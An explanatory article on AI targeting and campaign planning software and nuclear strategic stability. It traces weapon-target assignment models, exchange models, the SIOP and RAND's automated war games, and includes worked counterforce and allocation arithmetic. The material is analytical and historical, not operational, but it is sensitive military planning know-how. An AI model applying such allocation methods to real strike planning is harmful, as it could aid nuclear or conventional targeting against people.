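# AI targeting and campaign planning tools and strategic stability between nuclear powers

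## Nuclear war planning, strategic stability and the tools now being added

AI targeting and campaign planning tools are software that helps military staff find targets, match weapons to them, and write and revise war plans. A campaign is a series of operations over weeks or months. Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first, or to race for an advantage that would let it do so. The tools matter for strategic stability because a government relies on planning work to judge what a nuclear strike, its own or a rival's, would achieve, and software can now do more of that work.

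### What stability means

The word "stability" comes from physics, where a system is stable if it recovers after a disturbance. Outside physics, a paper from Air University, the US Air Force's college, finds no widely accepted definition. Washington and Moscow first agreed to use the phrase "strategic stability" in a joint statement of June 1990, according to PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), and governments have broadened its meaning ever since. In the narrowest sense, it means that no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. Some writers use it to mean the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear states, and others to mean peaceful relations in general. In the broadest sense, almost any new weapon or quarrel disturbs stability, so the claim that a piece of software does so tells us very little. The narrow sense gives a more specific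 test, which is whether any state now has more to gain by going first.

Thomas Schelling, the American economist, explained in 1960 why that question matters even when nobody wants a war. If each side's weapons can destroy the other's, fear of an attack is itself a reason to attack. First-strike stability is the part of strategic stability that depends on how much a side gains by striking first instead of second. A simple example shows how it can vary. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in fixed silos, with one warhead per missile and an 80 per cent chance that a warhead destroys the silo it attacks. A country that fires all its missiles destroys about 80 of the other's and has none left against the remaining 20, so striking first is a bad choice.

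If every missile carries three warheads, the attacker can send two warheads at each silo using only 67 missiles. If the two shots succeed or fail independently, each silo survives with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, so about four enemy missiles remain, carrying 12 warheads. The attacker still has 99. Twelve nuclear warheads would be a catastrophe for any country, and a leader at peace would have every reason to hold back. But a leader convinced that war is coming anyway would compare facing 12 warheads after striking first with facing 99 after waiting to be struck. The added warheads don't change either side's intentions, but they increase the pressure to strike first in a crisis.

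The defender can use the 12 survivors for a second strike, which is retaliation with the nuclear forces that survive an attack. States try to protect this ability by putting missiles on submarines or on trucks that move around. Attacks on an opponent's military forces, above all its nuclear ones, are called counterforce, as distinct from attacks on cities. The usual purpose is damage limitation, which means reducing the harm an opponent can do by destroying its weapons before launch or intercepting them afterwards. Counterforce doesn't imply a plan to strike first, since a state that has already been attacked may want to destroy the weapons the enemy has held back. But it is hard for an opponent to tell whether a state plans to strike first, because many of the weapons that would serve in retaliation would also serve in a surprise attack.

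Arms-race stability exists when rivals have no strong reasons to build up their forces in response to each other. In a crisis, a government that doubts its second-strike capability has hours or days to disperse its forces, raise their alert level or fire, but in peacetime it has years and can build more missiles.

A calculation like the one above leaves out much of what makes a crisis dangerous, such as bad advice, exhaustion, garbled messages and misread exercises. Cold War analysts concentrated on silo hardness and missile accuracy partly because they could quantify them. A planning tool has the same bias because it can only work with quantities that somebody has written down.

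### How a war grows

Most planning software now in service is for conventional war, so how a conventional war can turn nuclear matters as much as the incentives to launch a surprise attack. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 monograph from the US research institute RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Under this definition, heavier bombing is escalation only if it crosses such a threshold, which a single missile could also do.

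Escalation is deliberate when a state knowingly crosses a threshold because it expects to end up better off, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. It is accidental when the triggering event was a mistake, such as a bomber crew hitting the wrong target after a navigation error. It is inadvertent when an action goes as planned but crosses an opponent's threshold without the actor expecting it. In 1995 NATO air planners in Bosnia chose cruise missiles for one air-defence target purely because they suited the job, but Serbian leaders saw the first use of that weapon as a major escalation. The political scientist Barry Posen warned in the 1980s of a nuclear version, in which conventional NATO attacks on Soviet radars and missile submarines, each militarily sensible, might convince Moscow that it was about to lose the ability to retaliate.

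*Dangerous Thresholds* argues that threats can deter deliberate escalation but not inadvertent escalation, because the side that escalates inadvertently does not know that it has a choice to make. Knowing the opponent's thresholds in advance would help, but they exist only in the minds of leaders, who may not know how they would react until the event occurs. A planner can therefore tell a program to avoid a listed site, but nobody can enter a threshold that the opponent has not yet formed.

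### The stages of a nuclear plan

The American procedure is the best documented, though the plans themselves are secret. In *Planning for the Unthinkable*, a Federation of American Scientists survey, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) think other nuclear states probably select and check targets in broadly similar ways, though they rely heavily on inference for Russia and China.

US nuclear war planning starts with political guidance. The President sets broad aims, the Secretary of Defense turns them into objectives and limits, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff adds military detail, and the planning staff writes the plan. *Strategic Weapons* (1991), by the congressional auditor GAO, described these four steps. GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (2012) found that the process had stayed much the same, but the structure of the plan and the number of targets had changed.

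Guidance contains prohibitions as well as goals. Kristensen and colleagues describe a 1974 document from the Nixon administration that asked for moderate damage to facilities making up about 70 per cent of each enemy's war-supporting economy. It also told planners to withhold some attacks on the enemy's highest command, and on the sensors its leaders would need to understand what kind of attack was under way, so that someone would be left who could understand the situation and stop fighting. This is a campaign constraint, a limit that a plan must respect over a whole war. It rests on a theory of how the war might end, since a headquarters would be an excellent target on military value alone.

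The next step is the target list. Kristensen and colleagues describe a Defense Intelligence Agency database of vulnerability assessments and a National Target Base from which US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, selects and groups targets. The 1991 account had four categories of targets: nuclear forces, leadership, other military forces and war-supporting industry.

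In weapon allocation, planners decide which weapons go to which targets, usually to get the most expected damage from a fixed stock. They multiply the chances that a weapon survives until launch, reaches the target, works, and does the required damage. If the result is too low, they may assign a second weapon. They must then time the two carefully, because the first explosion can disable the second warhead on its way to the target. Planners must also hold some weapons back, because the Chairman's guidance calls for a secure reserve force, as GAO noted.

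The staff then packages the results as options of different sizes, so that the President can choose a response to any level of aggression. But the Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001) said that very few people in the White House or Congress had ever read the main war plan, and that even fewer understood the method that turned presidential guidance into a matrix of warheads and targets. Long before anyone proposed adding machine learning, leaders were relying on calculations they could not inspect.

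After execution, planners assess the damage and revise the plan for whatever forces remain on both sides. They also revise plans in peacetime, which used to be slow. The Cold War plan was a single integrated document, and when the Soviet Union collapsed and thousands of targets fell away, planners could not update it fast enough. Strategic Command rebuilt it as a "living" plan, then in 2003 replaced it with a family of smaller plans for a wider range of opponents. Planners have wanted faster replanning for decades, and it is one of the things the new tools are meant to provide.

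### Four kinds of software

The tools now on offer fall into four kinds, which serve different stages and produce quite different things.

| Kind | Stages | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion and target recognition | Target list, damage assessment | Images, radar tracks, intercepted signals, older databases | Candidate targets, each with a label, a position and a confidence score |
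| Allocation optimiser | Weapon allocation, timing | Targets with assigned values, weapon stocks, damage probabilities, constraints | A match of weapons to targets, with a total score |
| Course-of-action generator | Options, revision | Commander's aims, orders, intelligence summaries, doctrine | Several draft plans, in prose or as lists of tasks |
| Campaign simulation | Options, revision | A plan, both sides' forces, rules for how each side behaves | Losses, remaining stocks and outcomes over time, often across many runs |

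Sensor fusion combines reports from several sensors into one picture, and target recognition labels the objects in it. The best-known example is the computer vision of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. Such a system can mislabel a decoy as a launcher or miss a real one, and the location it reports is out of date once the launcher drives away. Its confidence score applies only to the label, not to whether attacking the object would be wise.

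A planning optimiser searches for the allocation, timing or sequence that scores best on a stated objective. It need not use machine learning, and the mathematics is not new. Its typical fault is that it ignores any consideration missing from the objective and the rules it is given. For example, if a hypothetical force has 100 missiles and the objective is maximum damage in the first attack, the best-scoring plan will use all 100 unless someone has entered a rule that 30 must stay in reserve.

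Course-of-action generators, which draft candidate military plans, are now often large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A generator can give a staff five drafts in the time it used to take to write one, but unless someone connects it to data on actual stocks and distances, a well-written draft is no evidence that the fuel will last. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, asks for explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments behind nuclear courses of action, because material written for a conventional purpose can end up in nuclear planning with no label on it.

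Campaign simulation runs a plan forward in time against an opponent who responds. The results depend on the rules that govern the opponent. Davis and Stan (1984) tried to formalise such rules at RAND in *Concepts and Models of Escalation*, using a decision model for escalation that RAND describes as part of its automated war gaming. A simulation can reveal problems that an optimiser's score misses, such as a plan that does best on the first day but leaves nothing to use on the tenth. Its forecasts can also look precise when they rest on a guess about the enemy's resolve.

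In a 2025 paper for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer sort decision-support systems by whether they describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend what to do. Such systems inform commanders but leave the decision to them. In this scheme, target recognition describes, simulation predicts, and the other two tools recommend. These categories matter less once a staff connects the programs. An object that a recognition system labelled with 70 per cent confidence may reach the optimiser as a list entry without the confidence figure, and the optimiser will treat it like any other entry.

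### Launch and warning are separate problems

Public debate about AI and nuclear weapons mostly concerns two other uses. One is automated launch, in which a machine authorises or carries out a nuclear strike without a human decision. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans must stay in control of that decision, and Shanahan regards this danger as well understood and relatively easy to prohibit. The other is early warning, the detection of an attack already on its way. The usual example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who declined in 1983 to report what proved to be a false alarm.

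US doctrine, as Shanahan describes it, separates planning from warning and launch. Warning is part of situation monitoring, launch is part of directing forces, and planning is its own function, as are force management and decision-making. A failed warning system misinforms leaders about whether they are under attack, and they have minutes to correct the error. A planning tool's wrong prediction of what an attack would do may sit in a briefing for months before anyone acts on it. Requiring a human to authorize a launch does nothing to catch the planning error, because the briefing has already informed that person's judgment.

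### How software that fires nothing could change the chance of war

Planning tools can affect the risk of nuclear war only by changing what people believe and what they then order. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, lists planning and decision support among the uses of AI that could raise or lower nuclear risk, depending on who uses them, how, and for what purpose.

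These tools could affect stability most directly by changing a leader's estimate of what a first strike would achieve. In the simplified example above, better tracking or allocation might cut the surviving warheads from 12 to three, or might only make a staff believe that it had. Shanahan calls this mistaken belief false confidence. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would make it more likely. A leader could equally learn from the same software that the 12 warheads would survive under any plan, which would be a reason to wait.

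Stability also depends on how capable a rival believes the tool is. The rival cannot see the software, so it has to guess, and a cautious government will guess high. It may then disperse its missiles earlier in a crisis or build more of them in peacetime, even if the tool is mediocre. McDonnell and colleagues treat this difficulty of judging how AI changes the military balance as a risk in itself.

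The scenario that requires the fewest assumptions starts in a conventional war, which McDonnell and colleagues consider the most likely path to nuclear use. Suppose a tool recommends striking a radar because destroying it would open a corridor for aircraft. The recommendation is correct, a commander approves it, and the strike succeeds. If the opponent also relied on that radar to detect a nuclear attack, it has lost part of its warning system in the middle of a war and has to decide what that loss means.

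## Weapon allocation models from the 1950s to the post-Cold War reviews

By the end of the 1950s, US Air Force staffs were testing nuclear attack plans on a computer, so there is a long record of what happens when a government uses calculated results in its planning. Almost all of the published record is American, and much of it concerns weapon allocation, a stage of planning that can be written as an exact mathematical problem.

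### The weapon-target assignment problem

Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to planning, call this form the weapon-target assignment problem. Each target has a value, and each weapon has some probability of destroying each target. The planner has to send the weapons where they will leave the least value standing. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, writes the quantity to be minimised as

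$$\sum_{i} a_i \prod_{j} (1 - p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the value of target $i$, $p_{ij}$ is the chance that one weapon of type $j$ destroys it, and $x_{ij}$ is the number of those weapons sent. Each $x_{ij}$ must be a whole number, and the total for each weapon type cannot exceed the stock. If the weapons succeed or fail independently, the product is the chance that a target survives all the weapons sent against it, and the whole expression is the expected surviving value. Minimising it maximises expected damage.

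The problem is nonlinear because weapons sent to the same target have diminishing returns. A second weapon matters only if the first fails. When each has a 0.5 chance of success, the first removes half of the target's original value on average, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. A linear problem, in which every extra unit adds the same amount, would be much easier to solve.

The weapon-target assignment problem is also NP-complete, meaning it belongs to a family of problems for which nobody has found a method that solves every large case quickly. The standard citation, used in *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2019) and elsewhere, is a 1986 conference paper by Lloyd and Witsenhausen. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014), which studies a related problem of dividing hazardous material among handlers,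 describes their proof as showing the problem to be "at least weakly" NP-complete. In the weak form, the hard cases are those that involve very large numbers. The same paper shows that if the number of targets is fixed, a program can get as close as desired to the best answer in a reasonable time.

Checking every possible allocation is impractical even for small cases. Twenty different weapons and 20 targets allow 20 to the power of 20 allocations, or about 10 to the power of 26, and a computer checking a billion of them every second would need more than three billion years. When the weapons are identical, though, the planner can easily find the best allocation by assigning them one at a time, each to the target where it adds most.

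Solvers for mixed weapons can now handle far larger problems. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2007) wrote in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* that no existing exact method could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets. Their own program solved cases of up to 80 weapons and 80 targets exactly, and came very close to the best answer with 200 of each in a few seconds. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, report a method that handles 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop and solves in seconds problems that used to take hours. It treats a whole package of weapons for one target as a single choice, starts with a few packages, and adds others only if they could improve the answer. Norkin instead replaces the curve of diminishing returns with short straight lines so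 that ordinary commercial software can solve the problem.

None of this work helps a planner find the right values for $a$ and $p$, since a faster solver only finds the best allocation for the values it is given.

### An example with four weapons

Suppose a planner has four weapons and two targets. Target A is worth 10 and target B is worth 4, and each weapon has a 0.5 chance of destroying whichever target it attacks. The table shows the expected damage each additional weapon adds.

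| Weapon sent to the same target | Added damage at A | Added damage at B |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3rd | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 4th | 0.625 | 0.25 |

The four largest entries are 5, 2.5, 2 and 1.25, so the best plan is to send three weapons to A and one to B, for a total of 10.75. An even split, which needs no computer, gives 10.5.

If the commander wants at least a 75 per cent chance of destroying B, the plan must assign it two weapons, because one gives only a 50 per cent chance and two give exactly 75 per cent. The optimiser then returns the even split and loses its advantage of 0.25, a little over 2 per cent. Norkin adds this kind of constraint to the standard problem because a plan can do well on average and still leave too high a chance that a vital target survives. Software has more room to improve on a rule of thumb in larger problems with many kinds of weapon, but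 the size of the improvement depends on the case, and difficult mathematics does not guarantee a large one.

The inputs matter more here than the search. The even split would be best without any constraint if B were worth 6 instead of 4. It would also be best if each weapon had a 0.8 chance of success instead of 0.5, because two weapons would then be nearly certain to destroy A and a third would be mostly wasted. Someone has to estimate that probability without having fought a nuclear war, and someone has to decide that one target is worth two and a half times another.

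### The Air Battle Model

Officers gave the US Air Force's Air Battle Model a complete plan for each side, and it played the two plans against each other rather than looking for the best allocation. Adams explained in *Developments in Air Targeting*, an article of the late 1950s in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, that the Air Force built the model because its intelligence analysts were unhappy with their own estimates. A typical estimate might have said that an attack would destroy 80 per cent of Soviet bombers and 90 per cent of their bases. Without timing, Adams pointed out, such an estimate is compatible with the Soviet Union delivering all of its nuclear weapons or none, since the bombers might have left before the attack arrived.

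He wanted to know how many fewer weapons the enemy would deliver because of American action. This is a better question, but the answer depends heavily on speed, so any staff that measures its plans this way will see a numerical benefit to attacking early. The same runs would also have shown how many Soviet weapons still got through, and a leader would have to know that number to be deterred.

The inputs to the Air-Battle Model were each side's bases, air defences, aircraft, target list and planned sorties. The program simulated about three days of fighting in short steps, perhaps 15 minutes each. In each step it moved aircraft along their routes, calculated losses to missiles and fighters, formed new groups of aircraft, assigned targets and recorded damage. It used random numbers to decide which planes the defences shot down, so two runs of the same war could end differently. The output was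 a chronological history of the war that showed how far each side had carried out its plan. *Simulation of Air Operations with the Air-Battle Model* (Adams and Jenkins, 1960) describes the plan converter and the set of output programs that accompanied the model.

Adams thought planners should look at the full range of possible results, since a country fights a war only once. A plan with a lower chance of success might have a less terrible worst case. He wanted intelligence estimates treated the same way. The Soviet Union might have no working intercontinental missiles in 1960, or it might have 100, and he thought analysts should run both cases, not just the most probable figure.

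Johnson reported in *Developments in Air Targeting*, a later article in the same series, that the model was in constant use for testing target systems, battle plans and strategies. Staff entered the model's simulated bomb burst points into another program, which calculated damage and radiation, and analysts then judged which installations could still operate. The Air Force moved the model from its intelligence branch to its plans directorate, although many of the analysts went with it.

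The model needed figures for enemy strike plans and for the capacity of enemy installations, and Johnson admitted that hunting for them could bring an analyst "to the point of despair". One officer used to end arguments by saying "You don't like our figure? Give me one of yours; I'll use it." The remark shows how uncertain some of the figures were, but it was a reasonable answer if somebody then reran the model with the other figure. Johnson says that reruns often showed which numbers mattered and which did not.

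### The Arsenal Exchange Model

An exchange model computes the damage and surviving forces on both sides after a nuclear attack and the reply to it. The best documented is the Arsenal Exchange Model, which the American aerospace company Martin Marietta developed from 1966 with its own money and the government's. In *Mathematical Formulation of the Arsenal Exchange Model*, Bozovich, Groover and colleagues (1973) explain that they worked with averages because a detailed simulation like the Air Force's would take too much computer time to run for many arsenals, objectives and scenarios. They believed that those choices affected the outcome most.

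In these models, two sides, RED and BLUE, take turns striking. The user enters the number, accuracy, reliability and explosive power of each side's weapons, and the size, hardness and defences of the targets. The user also gives each city a value, usually based on its population or industrial output.

A missile silo is hard to compare with a city as a target, because destroying a city hurts the enemy while destroying a silo only prevents harm to oneself. The user must therefore state how much damage to BLUE the RED side would give up to spare itself one unit of damage. The program first guesses what a BLUE missile is worth as a target and finds RED's best attack on that basis. It then works out BLUE's best reply with whatever has survived. From that reply it calculates how much harm one more surviving BLUE missile would have done, and uses the result as its new estimate of a missile's worth.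 It repeats the cycle until the attack stops improving. Bozovich and colleagues say that this normally ends at or near the best plan, though they had no proof that it always would.

The program allocated weapons using a method Hugh Everett published in 1963. The method assigns a penalty to the use of each type of weapon and adjusts the penalties until the number of weapons allocated matches the stock. By grouping similar weapons and similar targets, the program could allocate 25 types of weapon to 50 classes of target in 10 to 60 seconds. Later versions used linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best mix under a list of limits.

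The prices were useful in themselves because they showed what one more weapon of each type would contribute. In one test with invented forces, one type of RED missile was worth 1.26 times as much as another. Simple formulas based on reliability, yield and accuracy put the same ratio anywhere from 0.65 to 2.6, so a government choosing between the two could have used them to justify buying either.

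In one run that bears on stability, RED strikes first and tries to make BLUE's losses exceed its own by as much as possible, with no credit for destroying more than 70 per cent of BLUE. In the best plan BLUE loses 70 per cent of its industrial value and RED loses 62.8 per cent, which gives RED a score of 7.2. If RED never attacked, both sides would lose nothing and the score would be zero. Taken literally, the objective ranks a war that destroys most of RED's industry above no war at all. Bozovich and colleagues did not recommend such a war, and the objective makes sense for choosing among attacks once a war has started. But it is not suited to deciding whether to start one, and a briefing that shows a leader only the score would not make that clear.

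They also gave RED wrong information about its own weapons. When RED's missiles were less reliable than it believed, its score fell from −4.3 to −15.7 because it had allocated them badly. When the missiles were better than it believed, the error hurt RED almost as much. To make up for underrating them, RED would have needed nearly 400 more of its main missile, in addition to the 800 it had. Bozovich and colleagues concluded that considerable spending on tests might be worthwhile.

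In another run, RED learned which of its missiles had failed in flight and could take account of the failures. This information was worth about as much as 280 extra missiles. The figure applies only to an invented arsenal, but it suggests why a rival might worry about software that assesses damage after a strike or speeds up replanning. Better information can substitute for additional weapons, and a treaty that limits missiles does not restrict it.

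### Cheaper arsenals and better replies

Researchers outside the Arsenal Exchange Model project were asking similar questions. *Strategic Weapons Exchange Models* (1975) presents one model that allocates a fixed arsenal against the other side's population and retaliatory forces, and a companion model that finds the cheapest arsenal able to achieve an objective the user sets. The companion model is an aid to buying weapons, and the arsenal it recommends depends on how ambitious the objective is. If a government asks for the ability to destroy most of a rival's missiles, even the cheapest arsenal that can do so will frighten that rival.

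*An Optimizing Nuclear Exchange Model for the Analysis of Nuclear War and Deterrence* (1982) addressed the problem that Bozovich and colleagues had left open. In a two-strike war, the best first strike depends on the best reply, which depends in turn on what the first strike left standing. A search that improves a plan in small steps can get stuck at one that beats similar plans but is not the best overall. The 1982 formulation made it possible to find the best overall plan, or global optimum, for a war with four classes of strategic weapon on each side. It produced a set of war outcomes under different planning assumptions, which suited it to research on deterrence. The practical gain from a guaranteed optimum depends on how close the cruder methods already came, and Bozovich and colleagues believed that theirs came close.

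### The war plan and a test of six forces

The Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, was the Cold War plan that Strategic Command eventually replaced. It owed a good deal to rivalry between the services. RAND's *Thinking About America's Defense*, the memoir of the Air Force general Glenn Kent, credits him with "outflanking the leadership of the Navy" to help bring it about. The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, based at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, wrote the plan. *Strategic Deterrence in the Post START Era* (McCormick, 1992), a master's thesis by an Air Force captain, reports that the planners chose targets and then used large computer programs to pair them with weapons, a process that took many months. It also reports that the staff used the Arsenal Exchange Model every day.

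For years that staff's preferred measure was damage expectancy, the product of the probabilities that planners calculate for each weapon. An optimiser that uses this measure alone favours the targets that are easiest to destroy. McCormick preferred to multiply damage expectancy by the value of the target, so that the score would reflect what the enemy cared about. He also described how analysts controlled the program with campaign constraints they called "hedges". One hedge might limit land-based missiles to half the weapons sent against military targets, in case those missiles failed. Another might keep a minimum number of weapons for a later strike.

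Hedges lower the score because the objective assigns no value to what they provide. In the four-weapon example, keeping one weapon in reserve reduces the best total from 10.75 to 9.5, and the planner accepts that reduction in order to have a weapon left.

McCormick then used unclassified, notional data to ask whether six possible American forces could deter three kinds of opponent in the 1990s. He counted deterrence as successful if a force could destroy 80 per cent of the opponent's target value. The first opponent was the whole Commonwealth of Independent States, which had just replaced the Soviet Union. The second was a Third World country with a few nuclear weapons, which the United States would attack with conventional weapons only. The third was a single Commonwealth state, in a limited strike that then spread to all the others. START is the US-Soviet arms reduction treaty of 1991.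 The figures are percentages of target value destroyed.

| American force | Whole Commonwealth | Third World country | Limited strike that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| START levels | 82 | not tested | 66 |
| START levels, with fewer missiles and warheads | 68 | not tested | 42 |
| Bombers and submarines, plus conventional weapons | 84 | 81 | 77 |
| START levels, plus conventional weapons | 92 | 81 | 82 |
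| Reduced START force, plus conventional weapons | 82 | 81 | 73 |
| Submarines with single-warhead missiles, plus conventional weapons | 54 | 89 | 25 |

McCormick concluded that the three forces in the middle of the table would deter, but by his own 80 per cent standard only one of them, START levels with conventional weapons, passes all three tests. The other two fall short when the limited strike spreads. He may have been right to treat 77 per cent as close enough, since an enemy would not think differently at 80, but then the threshold had little effect on his conclusion.

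The target values were just as flexible. McCormick divided 20,000 points among classes of target and then among the targets in each class, so each target in a large class was worth little. A missile silo was worth less than one point and a hardened leadership bunker about 71. The optimiser would have neglected the silos, so he had to add a hedge that forced it to attack them. When the limited strike spread, he moved points from military targets to leadership. The submarine force had destroyed 50 per cent of the target value in the limited strike, but the same destruction counted for only about 10 per cent under the new target list and values.

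According to the thesis, the Arsenal Exchange Model could not measure stability. McCormick assumed that all forces were on full alert and that the United States would launch on warning, before enemy warheads could arrive, so missiles in vulnerable silos counted in full. But in the silo example, vulnerable missiles with several warheads each made striking first attractive. A force could therefore score well on deterrence because of the weapons that would make a crisis most dangerous.

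### Strategic Command's force-structure studies

Between 1991 and 1996, Strategic Air Command and its successor, US Strategic Command, produced six studies and briefings on how many nuclear weapons the United States needed. *The Matrix of Deterrence* (Kristensen, 2001) examined the declassified parts. Much of the reasoning started from the Phoenix Study of 1991, which condensed 40 years of targeting into rules of thumb. One unclassified example assigned 20 warheads to every eight aimpoints, to allow for missiles that fail and bombers that are shot down.

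At this ratio, a force of 6,000 warheads covers 2,400 aimpoints, and one of 1,000 covers 400. The requirement falls by 1,000 warheads if a president's guidance cuts 400 aimpoints from the plan, and rises by 1,000 if the guidance is vague enough for planners to add 400. Most of the inputs came from the target list and the required level of damage. Better allocation software could have changed the ratio slightly, but it could not have changed the guidance.

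The 1993 Sun City study compared nine possible forces. Strategic Command had told the Defense Secretary in November 1992 which one it preferred, and Sun City scored the others with a "penalty for capability lost" relative to that option, which came out first. If users write their preference into the objective, an optimiser can return the answer they started with even when its arithmetic is correct.

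Sun City did try to measure stability. One of its measures, the Stability Index, compared the cost of striking first with the cost of waiting, counting both damage suffered and damage not inflicted on the enemy. A higher index usually meant a more stable balance. Simplified to a ratio of warheads received, the index for the silo example with three warheads per missile is about 0.12, because a side receives 12 warheads if it strikes first and 99 if it waits. A ratio of 1 would mean that striking first made no difference. Such a ratio is useful because it directly measures the incentive to strike first, which a damage score does not. But Kristensen thinks that, as Strategic Command applied the index, it made a highly capable American force, including one able to strike first, look stabilising because such a force would discourage an opponent from attacking. The opponent would presumably not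 have seen that force as stabilising.

The later studies covered more opponents. Sun City Extended, in 1994, included 13 pages on wars with China, which planners had removed from the SIOP in 1982. A paper of September 1996 advised against going below 2,000 to 2,500 strategic weapons, and another, in December, repeated the case for flexible forces that could fight a nuclear war.

### How much influence the calculations had

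The models' influence is easiest to establish for war plans. The target planning staff used the Arsenal Exchange Model daily, and computer programs paired weapons with targets in the SIOP itself. But the largest changes to the plans had other causes. According to Kristensen, several years of review inside the Defense Department cut the number of targets in the SIOP from about 16,000 in the mid-1980s to about 7,000 in 1991. No solver could have produced a reduction on that scale, because it depended on people deciding that thousands of places no longer needed to be destroyed.

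Kristensen argues that the studies strongly shaped the START II treaty, the 1994 Nuclear Posture Review and the 1997 agreement between the American and Russian presidents at Helsinki. Some evidence supports this. The 1996 paper's floor of 2,000 to 2,500 weapons matches the range that the presidents adopted six months later. In 1994, Strategic Command also helped defeat a push for much deeper cuts by officials who could not easily match its expertise.

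The dates count against the stronger claim that Strategic Command dictated policy, which Kristensen does not make. President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts on his own initiative in September 1991, a few weeks after the Phoenix Study, and Kristensen says they left nuclear planners confused and uncertain. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed the framework for START II in June 1992, five months before Strategic Command briefed its preferred force. Politicians seem to have set the direction and the rough totals, and planners then had most say over which weapons made up those totals. Strategic Command's influence over planning against China was also limited. It lobbied for more such planning in 1994 but did not get China back into the SIOP until 1998, after a new presidential directive.

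The evidence that these models influenced budgets is weaker. Bozovich and colleagues and the 1975 models show how an exchange calculation could guide a purchase, and Adams listed missile and bomber mixes, base hardening and decoys among the questions planners were bringing to analysts. Showing that a government bought one missile over another because of a particular model run would require the budget papers as well as the model. It would also be hard to separate the calculation's influence from that of the service that wanted the missile.

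### What the calculations left out

McCormick's version of the Arsenal Exchange Model counted only the immediate effects of blast. It ignored fallout, the electromagnetic pulse that can disable electronics, and heat, which starts fires. A factory that withstands the blast may still burn down, but the program would count it as surviving and might assign another warhead to it. Planners who must reach a fixed level of damage will then ask for more weapons than they need, and the surplus becomes an argument against reducing the arsenal. The size of this effect depends on the targets, because fire does far more damage to a city than to a buried silo.

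Fallout would have made an attack more harmful to everyone, including neighbouring countries that took no part in the war. Johnson's colleagues were already calculating radiation in the late 1950s, so the technology could have accounted for fallout, but a damage score includes only the harm a planner is trying to cause.

Politics is harder to model. McCormick wrote that intentions, motives and values, often the most important things in a crisis, are not easy to quantify. Even the values assigned to targets are one government's guess about another's priorities, and an attack can convey something its planners did not intend. He cited a report that Iraq's interior minister said after the American air campaign of 1991 that Iraqis would have understood carpet bombing but did not understand precise attacks on a few selected targets.

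Of the factors their models omitted, the modellers worked hardest on faulty intelligence. Bozovich and colleagues described every weapon in three ways: its true characteristics, what its owner believed them to be, and what the enemy believed them to be. In their tests, moderate errors about the hardness, yield or reliability of BLUE's missiles did not change RED's best plan. That result is reassuring, but it covers only errors about quantities. An exchange model starts after somebody has decided that war is coming, so its inputs do not include a false belief that the other side is about to attack, which could do far more harm than a wrong figure for hardness.

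## Two Cold War computer models of a whole war

Exchange models begin after somebody has decided to attack. In the 1970s and 1980s, American analysts and Soviet intelligence officers each built software that also covered what came before, including why a leader might start a nuclear war or turn a conventional war into one. Analysts used the American system, the RAND Strategy Assessment System, to play out whole wars between simulated governments. The Soviet programme, RYaN, included a computer model that scored the Soviet Union's overall strength against that of the United States. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, thought a large enough gap might tempt Washington to strike.

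### Why RAND automated the war game

In a traditional political-military war game, teams of people play the governments. They can bluff, panic or misread each other, which an exchange model leaves out. But a game takes a long time and produces a single war. Nobody can rerun it with one assumption changed, because the players remember the first game.

Davis and Winnefeld (1983), in *The RAND Strategy Assessment Center*, described an attempt to combine the strengths of war games and calculations. Decision models that followed rules of thumb replaced the human teams. A separate model of the fighting linked nuclear and conventional forces, events in different regions and the operations of the armed services. Analysts could then run many scenarios and vary only the assumptions that interested them. The Director of Net Assessment, whose Pentagon office compares American military strength with that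 of rivals, supported the work.

Levin and Builder (1982), in *New Methods for Strategic Analysis*, saw another advantage in programmed players, which would make the reasons for their actions explicit and reproducible so that other people could dispute them. A human player may be unable to explain afterwards why they used a nuclear weapon, but an analyst can find the rule that led a programmed player to use one, change it and rerun the simulation.

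Bennett and Davis (1984) explained in *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis* that any or all of the players could be automated, so a person could play one side against a program. They also reported that the prototype had raised difficult questions about how to use people and machines together.

### How Sam and Ivan made decisions

At a seminar on battlefield uses of artificial intelligence, Shukiar (1985) described a RAND simulation of events before and during combat, joined to three rule-based agents. Two played the superpowers, and the third stood for all other countries. RAND called the simulated American leaders "Sam" and the Soviet ones "Ivan".

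To build an Ivan, the modellers first wrote down an "image" of how Soviet leaders might see their aims and strategy, then turned it step by step into rules precise enough to program. At the top level, a model of the national leadership set the leadership's aims and how far it would escalate. Below that, war plans took the place of the commanders in each region. Davis and Howe (1990), in *Representing Operational Strategies and Command-Control in the RAND Strategy Assessment System (RSAS)*, called these "analytic war plans". One such plan might include rules for choosing how many sectors to make the main effort in, and which ones, and for revising that choice as the campaign went on. RAND called the more detailed versions "branched scripts".

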